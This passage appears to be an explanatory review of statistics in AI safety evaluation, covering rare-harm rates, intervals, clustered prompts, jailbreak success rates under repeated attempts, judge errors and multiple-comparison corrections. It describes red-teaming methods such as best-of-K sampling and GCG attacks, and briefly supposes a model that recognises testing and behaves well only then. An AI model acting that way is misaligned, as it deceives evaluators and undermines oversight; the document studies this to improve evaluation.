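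Comparing two models is even harder when neither of them fails. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that 2,000 answers per model typically contain no failure. The failure rates of the original and fine-tuned models then have the same upper limit of 0.15%, so researchers can't tell whether fine-tuning made failures rarer. Estimating a failure rate with a 95% interval of plus or minus half the rate takes about 15 failures, or roughly 15,000 answers if one in 1,000 fails.

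### Where a benchmark stops being useful

How rare can a harm be before testing with more prompts is pointless? Kaur's answer compares two hypotheses, that the harm rate is $p$ or that it is only half of $p$. It then measures how far a clean result on $n$ prompts should shift the odds between them. The odds of the higher rate are multiplied by

$$\left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^n \approx e^{-np/2}$$

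For $p$ = 1% and 520 prompts, the factor is 0.07. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely would lower the probability of the higher one from 50% to about 7%. For $p$ = 0.1%, the factor is 0.77 and the probability falls only to 44%. A clean result is weaker evidence when the harm is rarer, because even the worse model would probably have passed.

If a clean result has to shift the odds by a factor $F$, and a benchmark can include at most $N$ independent prompts, the lowest harm rate it can test for is about $2\ln F/N$. With $F = 2$ and $N = 100{,}000$, this is 0.0014%, or one in 72,000. Kaur argues that below this rate, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and use other evidence. The claim is conditional, because nobody has reliable estimates of how often models would help with the most catastrophic kinds of misuse.

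The formula is correct, but the boundary depends on Kaur's choices. $F$ should reflect the stakes. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the two hypotheses start out equally likely, Kaur's decision rule requires a factor of 100. That takes 915 prompts at a harm rate of 1%, and 92,097 at 0.01%. The choice of "half of $p$" matters less, since comparing $p$ with a rate of zero would only halve the number of prompts.

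The ceiling of 100,000 is the most debatable choice. It is low for answers, since Beyer and colleagues judged more than five million generated answers for a comparison in an appendix. But those answers came from only 300 prompts, and the theorem counts only independent trials. The ceiling is high for prompts, because writing 100,000 distinct harmful prompts would be much more work than generating five million answers.

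One of the more striking claims in Kaur's introduction needs a correction. It says that at a 1% harm rate, finding no harmful answers in 520 prompts carries 1.4 times the evidence of finding one. Both results favour the safer hypothesis, because a model with a 1% harm rate should have produced about five harmful answers, but the wording suggests that a single harmful answer is evidence of danger. Kaur explains later in the paper that the direction of this evidence depends on the harm rate. With 520 prompts, a single harmful answer is evidence of danger only when the higher of the two rates being compared is below about 0.27%, which is where the most worrying harms would lie.

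Other methods can do better than sending more prompts. ALE artificially raises the frequency of a failure until it is easy to count, then calculates the rate under normal conditions. The method in "Estimating Tail Risks" needs fewer samples than brute force, but researchers must build an unsafe version of the model and rely on a language model as judge. Kaur suggests a skilled testing campaign. If testers would succeed 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against a safe one, one failed campaign is as strong evidence as a clean result on about 4,400 prompts at a 0.1% harm rate.

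Those percentages are illustrative and hard to measure, because the 90% requires a reference model known to be dangerous and the 10% requires an acceptable one. A campaign counts as a single trial, however many messages it contains, because each message depends on the replies to earlier ones. A tester who sends 100 probes in one campaign and reports $n = 100$ overstates the sample size a hundredfold.

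### Which interval to use

The usual 95% confidence interval, the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent observations follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that evaluations of language models often have too few observations for this. They simulated 80,000 evaluations with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions and a known true score, and checked how often each kind of interval contained that score. With 100 questions, the usual interval contained it only 92.5% of the time, and the bootstrap interval also fell short of 95%.

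At 100 questions the shortfall is small on average, but it is worst at the near-zero rates of harmful answers that safety tests tend to measure. The formula's interval has no width when a model gives no harmful answers, and it extends below zero when the model gives only one or two. Bowyer and colleagues instead recommend the Wilson interval, which Navaie used in his audit of alignment papers, or a Bayesian interval, which starts by treating every possible rate as equally likely and updates on the counts. After $k$ harmful answers on $n$ prompts, the updated distribution is a beta distribution with parameters $1+k$ and $1+n-k$, and the interval runs between its 2.5% and 97.5% points.

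| Method | 0 harmful answers out of 150 | 2 harmful answers out of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual formula | 0% to 0% | −0.5% to 3.2% |
| Exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) | 0% to 2.4% | 0.2% to 4.7% |
| Wilson | 0% to 2.5% | 0.4% to 4.7% |
| Bayesian, all rates equally likely | 0% to 2.4% | 0.4% to 4.7% |

Bowyer and colleagues consider the exact method too cautious, while Kaur recommends it for safety results. Judging by the table, the choice hardly matters as long as authors avoid the usual formula. There is still an argument for the exact method for claims about rare harm, because it guarantees at least 95% coverage at every true rate. In the main simulations of Bowyer and colleagues, the true score could be anything from 0% to 100%, so only about one in a hundred simulated models had a failure rate below 1%. Good average coverage across all the simulated models is therefore weak evidence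 of good coverage for those few.

They also recommend the Bayesian approach for comparing two models on small sets. In its simplest form, the researcher draws a few thousand values from each model's beta distribution, subtracts them in pairs, and takes the middle 95% of the differences as the interval. This version doesn't account for both models having answered the same prompts. They offer a more complicated version that does, and it can give narrower intervals.

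### Prompts that resemble one another

The calculations so far have assumed independent prompts. Many safety datasets contain families of similar requests, such as several versions of a question about making the same weapon. A model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others, so each additional version gives less new information. The intraclass correlation $\rho$ measures how alike the results within a family are, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are always identical. If every family has $m$ members, the variance of the average rises by a factor called the design effect:

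$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Dividing the number of prompts by this factor gives the effective sample size. With families of 25 and $\rho = 0.1$, the design effect is 3.4, so AdvBench's 520 prompts would be worth about 153 independent ones. Repeated answers are worth less than new prompts for the same reason. Ten answers to one prompt form a family of ten, and $\rho$ is one third on Miller's assumption of evenly spread difficulty. The design effect is then 4, so 1,500 answers are worth 375 independent ones. This gives the standard error of 2.6 points from the opening section.

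For families of unequal size, Miller gives a formula that works directly from the scores:

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i}(s_{i,c}-\bar{s})\Big)^2}$$

Here $s_{i,c}$ is the score on prompt $i$ of family $c$, and $\bar{s}$ is the overall average. The formula sums the differences from the average within each family, then squares each sum. Differences in opposite directions cancel before the squaring and differences in the same direction add up, so the standard error is larger when prompts in the same family succeed or fail together. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one, which made the test only as precise as one with about 1,000 independent questions.

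Estimates of $\rho$ vary widely across other tests. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured $\rho$ at 0.74 for school maths problems that share a template, but only 0.037 for programming tasks from the same software project. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of advice on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule and a $\rho$ of about 0.9. Its thousands of questions give as much information as about 130 independent ones, which makes its intervals six times wider than if all were independent.

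Qiu also checked whether the design effect predicts how much scores vary across repeated draws. He drew 100 maths problems, either from 100 different templates or from 10 templates with 10 variants each. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points with 100 templates and 9.2 with 10. With 10 templates, an ordinary 95% interval contained the true score only 51% of the time. The simple formula predicted a 2.8-fold increase in the standard deviation, but the actual increase was 3.5-fold, mainly because the 100 templates were a large share of those available, which made scores from that draw unusually steady.

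Correcting the interval afterwards works poorly if there are few families. Resampling whole templates raised coverage from 51% to 85%. When all the programming tasks came from one project, the same method's interval never contained the true score, because one family can't show how much families differ. Qiu instead estimates $\rho$ beforehand, from earlier results on the same benchmark or from a pilot, and widens the interval accordingly. With one answer per problem, this restored coverage to 93–98% in the designs with few families.

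Safety researchers would need to know $\rho$ for their own prompts. Beyer and colleagues describe the prompts in AdvBench and XSTest as highly repetitive, but that description isn't a measurement, and Kaur's value of 0.1 is an illustration. If $\rho$ were 0.1 for AdvBench and its prompts came in families of 25, the upper limit after a clean result would rise from 0.57% to about 1.2%, using a model of related prompts that Kaur recommends. Applying the rule of three to the 153 effective prompts, a shortcut Kaur calls a rough approximation, would give 2%.

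Related prompts don't always undermine a finding. *CuRSE-Bench* (2026) tests whether safety checks for image generators miss content that is harmful in a particular culture. Its 10,709 culture-specific prompts come from only 1,452 underlying harms. The main analysis averages the results within each of 1,410 groups of related prompts, then tests those averages. The main measure, a gap in scores calculated for each culture-specific prompt, averaged 0.80 (95% interval 0.74 to 0.86), compared with 0.82 when every prompt counted separately. The same measure was close to zero on a separate set of control prompts. Averaging within groups made little difference to the result because there were more than 1,400 groups and the gap was large.

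All of these corrections assume that there are many separate families. A model that recognises it is being tested could break that assumption, because one decision to behave well would then determine every answer. Kaur argues, without proving it, that this would make the limits on benchmarks tighter. A tester who got a clean result on 520 prompts would have observed only one decision, and running 100,000 more prompts in the same recognisable style would only repeat that observation.

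## What do error bars on attack success rates leave out?

A confidence interval computed from harmful prompts shows how far an attack success rate might move if researchers drew other prompts of the same kind. It leaves out the effect of whatever they held fixed, such as the number of attempts per prompt, the judge and the software settings. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, a small open model, without any attack. They collected one answer to each request, and none of their three judges rated any of the answers harmful. The exact 95% interval for 0 out of 50 is 0% to 7%, which is correct only for one answer per request. When they collected 100 answers to each request at the same temperature (the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words), even the judge with the lowest count found at least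 one harmful answer to half of the requests.

### Rates with different numbers of attempts

Many papers count a request as a success if any of $K$ attempts draws an answer that the judge labels harmful. For $n$ requests, the rate is

$$\mathrm{ASR}_K = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{at least one of } K \text{ attempts on request } i \text{ succeeds}\big]$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if not. If each attempt on a request succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is

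$$1-(1-p)^K$$

With $p$ = 1%, one attempt succeeds 1% of the time, but 90 attempts with the same attack on the same model produce at least one success about 60% of the time. Both figures are correct because they estimate different quantities.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which researchers have to define before they can measure it. The definition needs a criterion for success, a population of harmful requests, the attacker's resources and access, and a rule for combining several attempts into one result. They argue that a comparison of two rates is meaningful if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and each rate is a good measurement of its own underlying probability (measurement validity).

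They explain conceptual coherence with a medical trial. If researchers compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the standard treatment, nobody would accept the result, however many patients took part. Jailbreak papers make comparisons like this. One paper reported a success rate of 89% for its own method on Llama 2 13B and 31% for a rival method, GCG. The new method sampled 392 answers to each request and submitted the most promising one to the judge, while GCG got one answer. If a request draws a harmful answer 1% of the time, 392 independent attempts have a 98% chance of producing at least one. Some of the 58-point gap may reflect a better method, but we can't tell how much from these two rates.

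The one-attempt rate is also a poor guide to the success rate over many attempts, which depends on how success is spread across requests. Suppose two models each give harmful answers 10% of the time. One always complies with 10 requests out of 100 and always refuses the other 90, so an attacker who tries each request 50 times still succeeds on only 10% of them. The other has a 10% chance of complying on each attempt at any request, so the same attacker would succeed on about 99.5%. A test with one answer per request can't distinguish these models, even with a million requests.

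Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder version of this in an experiment with 100 requests. The success rate for a single attempt stayed near 20% under most sampling settings, but the rate of at least one success in 49 attempts rose with the temperature. Higher temperatures made success less likely on many requests but raised others from almost no chance to a small one, and a small chance per attempt is often enough to produce a success in 49 attempts.

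They also criticise a comparison of 17 jailbreak methods that allowed each method about 50 attempts but gave the unmodified requests only one. When they sent the unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, at a very high temperature, 83% of the requests succeeded. The best of the 17 methods had scored 88% on that model, and most of the others were below 60%. The two experiments used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they are a good reason to give the baseline as many attempts as the attack.

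Changing the number of attempts can even reverse a ranking. On another small model, Vicuna 7B, Nguyen and colleagues measured success rates of 64% for one attack and 32% for another. When they limited both attacks to five answers per request, the rates became 16% and 66%. Both gaps would be statistically significant in an ordinary test on 50 requests, but in opposite directions. The new limit also came with a cut from five separate searches to one for the first attack, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

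### Refusals that depend on luck

The formula for $K$ attempts matters only if the same request can get different answers. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) measured how often this happens by sending 876 harmful requests to four open models, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A language model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label across the 20 answers.

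These changes don't by themselves make the ordinary interval wrong. When a researcher samples one answer per prompt, the usual standard error already includes the randomness of that answer, as Miller's split of the variance shows. Larsen's percentages are also $K$-attempt figures, because a request has more chances to change label in 20 answers than in five. For Llama 3.1 8B, 23.6% of requests changed label across five seeds at the highest temperature and 27.3% across all 20 answers.

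The instability is a bigger problem for claims about individual requests. For the same model, a single answer had a 92.5% chance of matching the label Larsen derived from many samples. Part of the mismatch comes from the judge. With a different judge, 32% of requests changed label on this model instead of 27.3%. Labels changed most often where people might disagree about what counts as harm. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers shared a label, which was true of 89% of copyright requests but 22% of hacking requests.

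### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

Testing every request 1,000 times is expensive, so Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, try to predict the result from fewer attempts. Their method, SABER, assumes that success probabilities vary across requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. It works in three steps:

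1. Make $n$ attempts on every request, for example 100, and count the successes.
2. Find the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make those counts most likely.
3. Extrapolate from the measured rate at $n$ attempts to a larger number $N$.

The version that Feng and colleagues found best in most cases uses

$$\mathrm{ASR}_N \approx 1-(1-\mathrm{ASR}_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

$1-\mathrm{ASR}_n$ is the share of requests for which all $n$ attempts have failed. If 60% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and $\alpha$ is 0.4, making ten times as many attempts multiplies the remaining 40% by $0.1^{0.4}$, or about 0.4, so the predicted rate at 1,000 attempts is 84%. The rate climbs faster when $\alpha$ is larger, so an attack with a lower one-attempt rate can overtake its rival. In one experiment on GPT-4.1-mini, this happened by the 15th attempt.

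Using 100 attempts per request, SABER predicted the attack success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline. The paper's introduction gives 1.25 instead of 1.66, but either would be accurate enough for most purposes.

SABER's weak point is its assumption that success rates across requests follow a beta distribution. A request that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts will almost always show no success in 100, so the data can't distinguish it from a request that never succeeds. The forecast for such requests therefore depends on whether the beta curve is right near zero, and errors there matter more for a forecast at a million attempts than at 1,000. The fitted values also apply only to one combination of requests, attack, model and judge. Because SABER counts whatever the judge labels a success, it extrapolates the judge's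 mistakes along with the model's.

### When the judge is wrong

Nguyen and colleagues also tested eight attacks on three small open models, using the same 50 requests each time, and labelled the answers in three ways. Keyword matching counted an answer as a success if it contained none of a list of refusal phrases. A trained classifier gave each answer a risk score. A larger language model checked whether the answer refused, how specific it was and how convincing it was. For an attack that relies on translating the request, the three judges gave these results:

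| Judge | Successes out of 150 | Rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 144 | 96.0% | 91.5% to 98.2% |
| Trained classifier | 94 | 62.7% | 54.7% to 70.0% |
| Language model | 4 | 2.7% | 1.0% to 6.7% |

The intervals are slightly too narrow because each request appears three times, once per model, but correcting for this would not close the gaps. The attack ranked first of the eight under keyword matching and last when a language model judged the answers. A review of 50 answers from one of the models showed why: 31 only translated the request back into English, neither refusing nor helping.

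Nguyen and colleagues don't claim statistical significance for any of their differences, because they ran the whole experiment only once. They also did not validate their judges independently. Their caution is right for the closer rankings, but chance can't plausibly explain a gap of 93 points. One judge isn't simply stricter than another either, since a different attack scored 0 out of 150 with the classifier and 56 out of 150 with the language model.

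Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the bias that a judge introduces. If the true success rate is $\alpha$ (no relation to SABER's parameter), the judge catches a share TPR of the harmful answers, and it wrongly flags a share FPR of the harmless ones, the measured rate will on average be

$$\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

In their example, two models both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of each model's answers. The measured rates average 60% for one and 46% for the other because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on them. For the first model, it catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 30% of harmless ones. For the second, it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16%. Using more prompts makes a significance test more likely to report a difference between these equally safe models, and with 1,000 prompts per model it almost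 certainly would.

The same formula shows how much uncertainty the usual interval misses. Solving it for the true rate gives

$$\alpha=\frac{\text{measured rate}-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}$$

Suppose the measured rate is 60%, and the researchers estimate the judge's error rates by checking 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers by hand. They find the 90% and 30% of the example. The corrected rate is 50%, but its interval has to allow for chance in the hand-checked sample as well as in the prompts:

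| Prompts | Usual 95% interval around the measured rate | 95% interval around the corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | ±8 points | ±18 points |
| 10,000 | ±1 point | ±13 points |

With 10,000 prompts, nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the judge, and only hand-checking more answers can reduce it. Kaur calls the diagnosis by Chouldechova and colleagues qualitative, which is fair in that they don't calculate how much evidence a test provides. But their formula does give the size of the bias once someone has measured the judge's errors.

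A judge's mistakes can change a published conclusion. In the comparison of o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the gap on harmful requests had a p-value of 0.004 when an automatic judge labelled the answers. People had also checked the answers for the original paper, and Beyer and colleagues repeated the test with those labels. The share of safe answers rose from 87.5% to 92% for o1 and from 78.9% to 90% for Claude, and the p-value rose to 0.38. The automatic judge had been harsher on Claude, which accounted for most of o1's apparent safety advantage.

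*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) suggests that judges often mislabel answers. It compares four widely used judges with human labels for 6,642 answers, which came from five attacks on four open models. On a balanced set, where half of the answers were harmful, the judges did only slightly better on average than the 50% expected from guessing. For unmodified requests, one judge correctly labeled 45% of one model's answers and 58% of another's. Combining judges did not solve the problem, since they were sometimes wrong even when they agreed almost unanimously.

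This result applies to a hard subset of answers. Labelling everything would have cost too much, so people labelled only answers that a separate judge had already flagged as harmful. This left out the plain refusals, which are easy to recognise. The result therefore shows that judges are poor at telling real successes from false alarms, not that they are near chance on all answers. False alarms also seem to have been frequent. People rated 1,437 of the flagged answers harmful and 5,205 harmless, so only about 22% of the flags were correct, although the text prints 78% beside the 1,437.

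The study corrects each attack's success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are harmful. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported rate had the lowest corrected rate. The correction removes false alarms but doesn't add harmful answers that the judge missed, so corrected rates could be too low. Nobody could count the missed answers because the unflagged answers hadn't been labelled.

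Repeated attempts raise the chance of a false alarm as well as the chance of a real success. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, and its mistakes are independent, 90 harmless answers will produce at least one false alarm about 60% of the time. This probably explains some of the high success rates that Nguyen and colleagues found when they sent each unmodified request 100 times. Keyword matching gave a rate of 100%, the classifier 80% and the language model 50%, while an informal reading of the answers suggested 42%.

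*The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) uses the opposite rule and counts an attack prompt as a success only if the judge returns a harmful verdict ten times out of ten. This lowered success rates by 12 to 24 points compared with a single verdict, but did not change the order of the attacks. The drop disappeared when the randomness was removed from the judge, so it came from the judge and not from the models under attack. The test set had only ten prompts, so the exact size of the drop is unreliable. The paper also contradicts itself about whether a more random judge raises or lowers the success rate. Under the ten-verdict rule, more randomness should lower the rate, because an answer that the judge flags half the time will be flagged ten times in a row only about once in 1,000 tries.

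Error bars also don't show whether the requests are actually harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities from the comparison of 17 methods. They found that answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. A high success rate on such requests is weak evidence that a model is unsafe, even if the judge labels every answer correctly.

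### Settings that papers rarely mention

Researchers also make many small technical choices when they run an attack. Beyer and colleagues measured the effect of several by running GCG against Llama 3.1 8B on 100 requests, changing one detail at a time. These details included the chat template, which is the fixed text that marks where the user's message and the model's answer begin, and the token filter, which excludes text that a real user couldn't send.

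| Setup | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Reference setup | 77% |
| Default chat template from a popular software library | 85% |
| Token filter from a common GCG implementation | 78% |
| Token filter that allows more characters | 73% |
| Lower numerical precision | 71% |
| No system message (the developer's standing instructions) | 47% |

Excluding the last row, the rate ranged from 71% to 85% across reasonable choices of settings. The 95% interval for 77 successes on 100 requests is slightly wider, from 68% to 84%, but it measures uncertainty from the choice of requests. That can't explain the differences between the six setups, because they all used the same requests. With 5,000 requests, the interval would shrink to about ±1 point, but the effect of the settings would remain.

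Some of the 14-point range may be luck, because GCG searches partly at random and Beyer and colleagues report a single rate for each setup. Luck is much less likely to explain the 30-point drop without a system message. In a separate experiment on Llama 2, mishandling one invisible whitespace token lowered GCG's success rate from 91% to 63%. A mistake like this produces no error message, so a researcher could easily report the lower figure as evidence that the model is robust.

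### Mainstream evaluations

Implementation details also change scores in mainstream evaluations. In 2023, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, investigated why LLaMA-65B scored lower than expected on its public leaderboard for MMLU, a set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. Two programs for running the test gave the model about 64%, and a third gave it 49%. One important difference was that the third program compared the probabilities of the full answer texts, whereas the original MMLU program compared only the letters A to D. With 14,000 questions, the usual error bar extends less than one point either side of the score, so it would not have revealed the 15-point discrepancy.

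In research outside safety, too, a system's score can depend heavily on which model judges it. Nguyen and colleagues had three models rate the general quality of answers from 1 to 10, with and without references to supposed sources. Adding a web address lowered Qwen3 8B's average rating of the answers from 7.77 to 5.57 but left Llama 2 7B's almost unchanged. A made-up source is arguably a good reason for a lower mark, so this doesn't prove that either model is wrong.

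Many mainstream tests, such as maths tests, avoid this problem because they have an answer key. Safety researchers have no answer key for requests for dangerous instructions, so they must decide what counts as harmful and then trust a judge to apply that decision.

The number of attempts affects success rates in both AI safety and mainstream machine learning papers. Programming benchmarks often include it in the name of the score, as in "pass@1" or "pass@100", so readers can see what they are comparing. Chouldechova and colleagues found that jailbreak papers frequently define the success rate ambiguously and omit the calculation from their published code. The omission is more serious in safety work, because a programmer can usually test the attempts and discard the failures, while a developer trying to prevent harm can't take back one harmful answer out of 100.

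## Do papers correct for making many comparisons?

Among the mainstream papers that anyone has checked, few correct for multiple comparisons, and nobody seems to have checked safety papers. A results table that compares eight methods has 28 pairs to test. If all eight are equally good and a researcher tests every pair at the 5% level without correction, 1.4 tests will come out significant on average. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be $1 - 0.95^{28}$, or 76%.

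Tests within one table aren't independent, because they share methods. A method with a lucky score looks better than several of its rivals at once, so false positives tend to occur together. The average is still 1.4 false positives per table, but more tables have none than if the tests were independent. If the eight scores have independent errors of the same size, the chance of at least one false positive is about 51%. That is lower than the 76% for independent tests, but still about ten times the 5% that a reader might expect.

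### Three corrections on one set of p-values

Suppose a paper compares a defended model with an undefended one on five sets of harmful prompts and gets p-values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.020, 0.045 and 0.300. Without correction, four of the five results are significant at the 0.05 level.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests, so with five tests each p-value has to be below 0.01. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances, so the five tests together have at most a 5% chance of producing any false positive.

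Holm's procedure goes through the p-values in order and relaxes the threshold as it goes:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4, then 0.05/3, and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold. That result and all the later ones are not significant.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure also sorts the p-values, but compares the $i$-th smallest of $m$ with $0.05 \times i/m$. It then finds the largest p-value below its threshold and counts that result, and every result with a smaller p-value, as significant.

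| p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.010, significant | 0.010, significant | 0.010, significant |
| 0.011 | 0.010, not | 0.0125, significant | 0.020, significant |
| 0.020 | 0.010, not | 0.0167, not | 0.030, significant |
| 0.045 | 0.010, not | Already stopped | 0.040, not |
| 0.300 | 0.010, not | Already stopped | 0.050, not |

Bonferroni and Holm both control the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false positive among all the tests. Holm never finds fewer significant results than Bonferroni and needs no extra assumptions, so Bonferroni's only advantage is simplicity. Benjamini–Hochberg controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the significant results. If a paper uses it at a 5% rate and lists 40 significant results, up to about two of them are expected to be false.

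Krishnamachari recommends Benjamini–Hochberg for papers that run many tests and report which ones were significant. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, considers it less suitable for comparing learning algorithms because researchers would have to decide what false discovery rate is acceptable. This objection is weak, since they also have to decide on the usual 5% threshold. A better reason to use Holm's procedure is that a paper often makes one headline claim, and readers need to know that this claim isn't one of the false positives that Benjamini–Hochberg allows.

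When tests overlap, the choice of correction can greatly change how many results are significant. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (2026) compares the acceptance rates of papers on 146 topics with the overall rate. Without correction, 59 topics differ significantly, while about seven would be expected to by chance. Benjamini–Hochberg leaves 49 and Holm leaves 19. Many papers belong to more than one topic, so the tests are dependent, and Benjamini–Hochberg guarantees its error rate only for independent tests and some kinds of dependence. A stricter version, Benjamini–Yekutieli, is valid under any dependence and leaves 31. The claim that acceptance rates vary by topic holds under every procedure, but which topics count as unusual depends on the one used.

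Researchers also have to decide which tests to correct together. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), a study of language model reliability, applies Holm's procedure to all 24 of its main p-values at the 1% level, so the smallest has to be below about 0.0004. It then repeats the correction separately for each claim. If a claim rests on six tests, the smallest p-value only has to be below about 0.0017. The paper discloses that it chose the smaller groups after seeing the results of the stricter correction, and it treats them as secondary. Both are good practice, because an author who is free to choose the groups afterwards can usually find a grouping in which a favourite result stays significant.

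Some papers don't correct for multiple comparisons at all. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) reports 18 significance tests at the 5% level. If the tests were independent and no effect were real, there would be at least one false positive about 60% of the time. The paper argues that a mechanical correction would add little honesty because every result already comes with its effect size and standard error. This argument is partly convincing, since a reader who has all 18 p-values can apply Holm's procedure in a minute, but it fails when a paper reports only its significant results.

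### What mainstream papers do

Demšar examined 174 papers from the International Conference on Machine Learning between 1999 and 2003 that compared at least two learning methods, and found that only a few papers a year used the Bonferroni correction. His yearly percentages imply that about six papers a year (about 29 in total) tested one method against several others or tested every pair of methods. "A few" could therefore be as many as half of the papers that needed the correction. That would be close to the result of Shepperd and colleagues, who found that five of the 12 software defect papers with more than one test corrected fully.

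*Student Success Prediction in MOOCs* (2017), a review of models that predict how students will do in online courses, found no paper that acknowledged the problem of multiple comparisons when interpreting significance. Machine learning isn't unusual in this respect. *Hidden Multiplicity in Multiway ANOVA* (2014) checked six leading psychology journals from 2010 and found corrections in only about 1% of the papers that used multiway analysis of variance, which tests several factors and their interactions at once. Researchers can easily think of a two-factor analysis as one test, but it includes three, which give a 14% chance of at least one false positive if they are independent.

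A researcher can often avoid most of the problem by asking a narrower question. Someone who proposes a new method and compares it with seven rivals needs seven tests, not 28. Demšar shows the difference with four versions of a program that builds decision trees, tested on 14 datasets. He ranked the versions on each dataset and averaged the ranks. Two versions differ significantly if their average ranks differ by at least

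$$CD = q\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}}$$

where $k$ is the number of methods, $N$ is the number of datasets, and $q$ depends on how many comparisons the researcher makes. The largest gap was 1.18, between the standard version and one with two tuned settings. When every version is compared with every other, the critical difference is 1.25 and nothing is significant. When the three tuned versions are compared only with the standard one, it is 1.16 and the largest gap is significant. The researcher has to choose the question before seeing the data, or the narrower one becomes another hidden choice.

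Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2017), in *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing*, examine papers on language tasks, which often test a new algorithm on many datasets and count those where the improvement has a p-value below 0.05. If the algorithm were no better on any dataset, 100 independent datasets would still produce at least one such result 99.4% of the time. Demšar gives an example of the opposite problem, in which one algorithm beats another on each of 1,000 datasets but never significantly. The count of significant wins would be zero, although luck could hardly explain 1,000 wins in a row. Counting significant results can therefore make an algorithm look better or worse than it is.

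Dror and colleagues separate the number of datasets on which an algorithm is better from the question of which datasets they are. To show that it is better on at least $u$ of $N$ datasets, a researcher sets aside the $u-1$ smallest p-values and tests whether the rest still contain any real effect. Applied to the five p-values above with a Bonferroni test, this works as follows:

| Claim | Calculation | Result |
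|---|---|---|
| Better on at least 1 of 5 | 5 × 0.004 | 0.020, supported |
| Better on at least 2 of 5 | 4 × 0.011 | 0.044, supported |
| Better on at least 3 of 5 | 3 × 0.020 | 0.060, not supported |

If the datasets are independent, the researcher can instead use Fisher's method, which pools all the remaining p-values. For "at least 3 of 5" it gives a p-value of 0.012, so the defence works on at least three of the prompt sets, although Holm's procedure identifies only two of them. Fisher's method isn't valid if the datasets overlap, but Bonferroni still is. Demšar repeats a remark that Bonferroni assumes independence, which is incorrect.

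Most papers have nothing to correct because they don't run tests. Only 3% of the papers that Király and colleagues read formally compared the new method with a rival. Authors instead bold the best number in each column. If eight methods are equally good, each has a one in eight chance of winning a given column, so a new method has a 74% chance of winning at least one of ten independent columns. The winning number also tends to be too high, just as the best of several training runs is. Researchers can correct significance tests for many comparisons by tightening the threshold, but bolding has no threshold, so some method wins every column however small the gap.

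### Choices that don't appear in the table

Readers can allow for 28 comparisons if they can see them, but not for the seeds, checkpoints (saved copies of a model from different stages of training) and metrics that the author tried and left out. Krishnamachari points out that choosing the metric, cutoff or subset after looking at the data in effect means running many more tests than the paper reports. He recommends choosing one primary metric in advance and reporting every configuration.

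A team that measures the rate of harmful answers from five equally safe checkpoints and publishes the lowest makes its model look safer than it is. Retesting the chosen checkpoint on new prompts removes this bias.

A dispute over Chatbot Arena, a popular public leaderboard for language models, is the best-documented case of this kind of selection. Visitors compare two anonymous answers to their question and vote for the better one, and a statistical model turns the votes into a score for each system. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied about two million of these contests, covering 243 models, and found that some companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google tested ten between January and March 2025. Many of the researchers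 work at Cohere, which also competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this.

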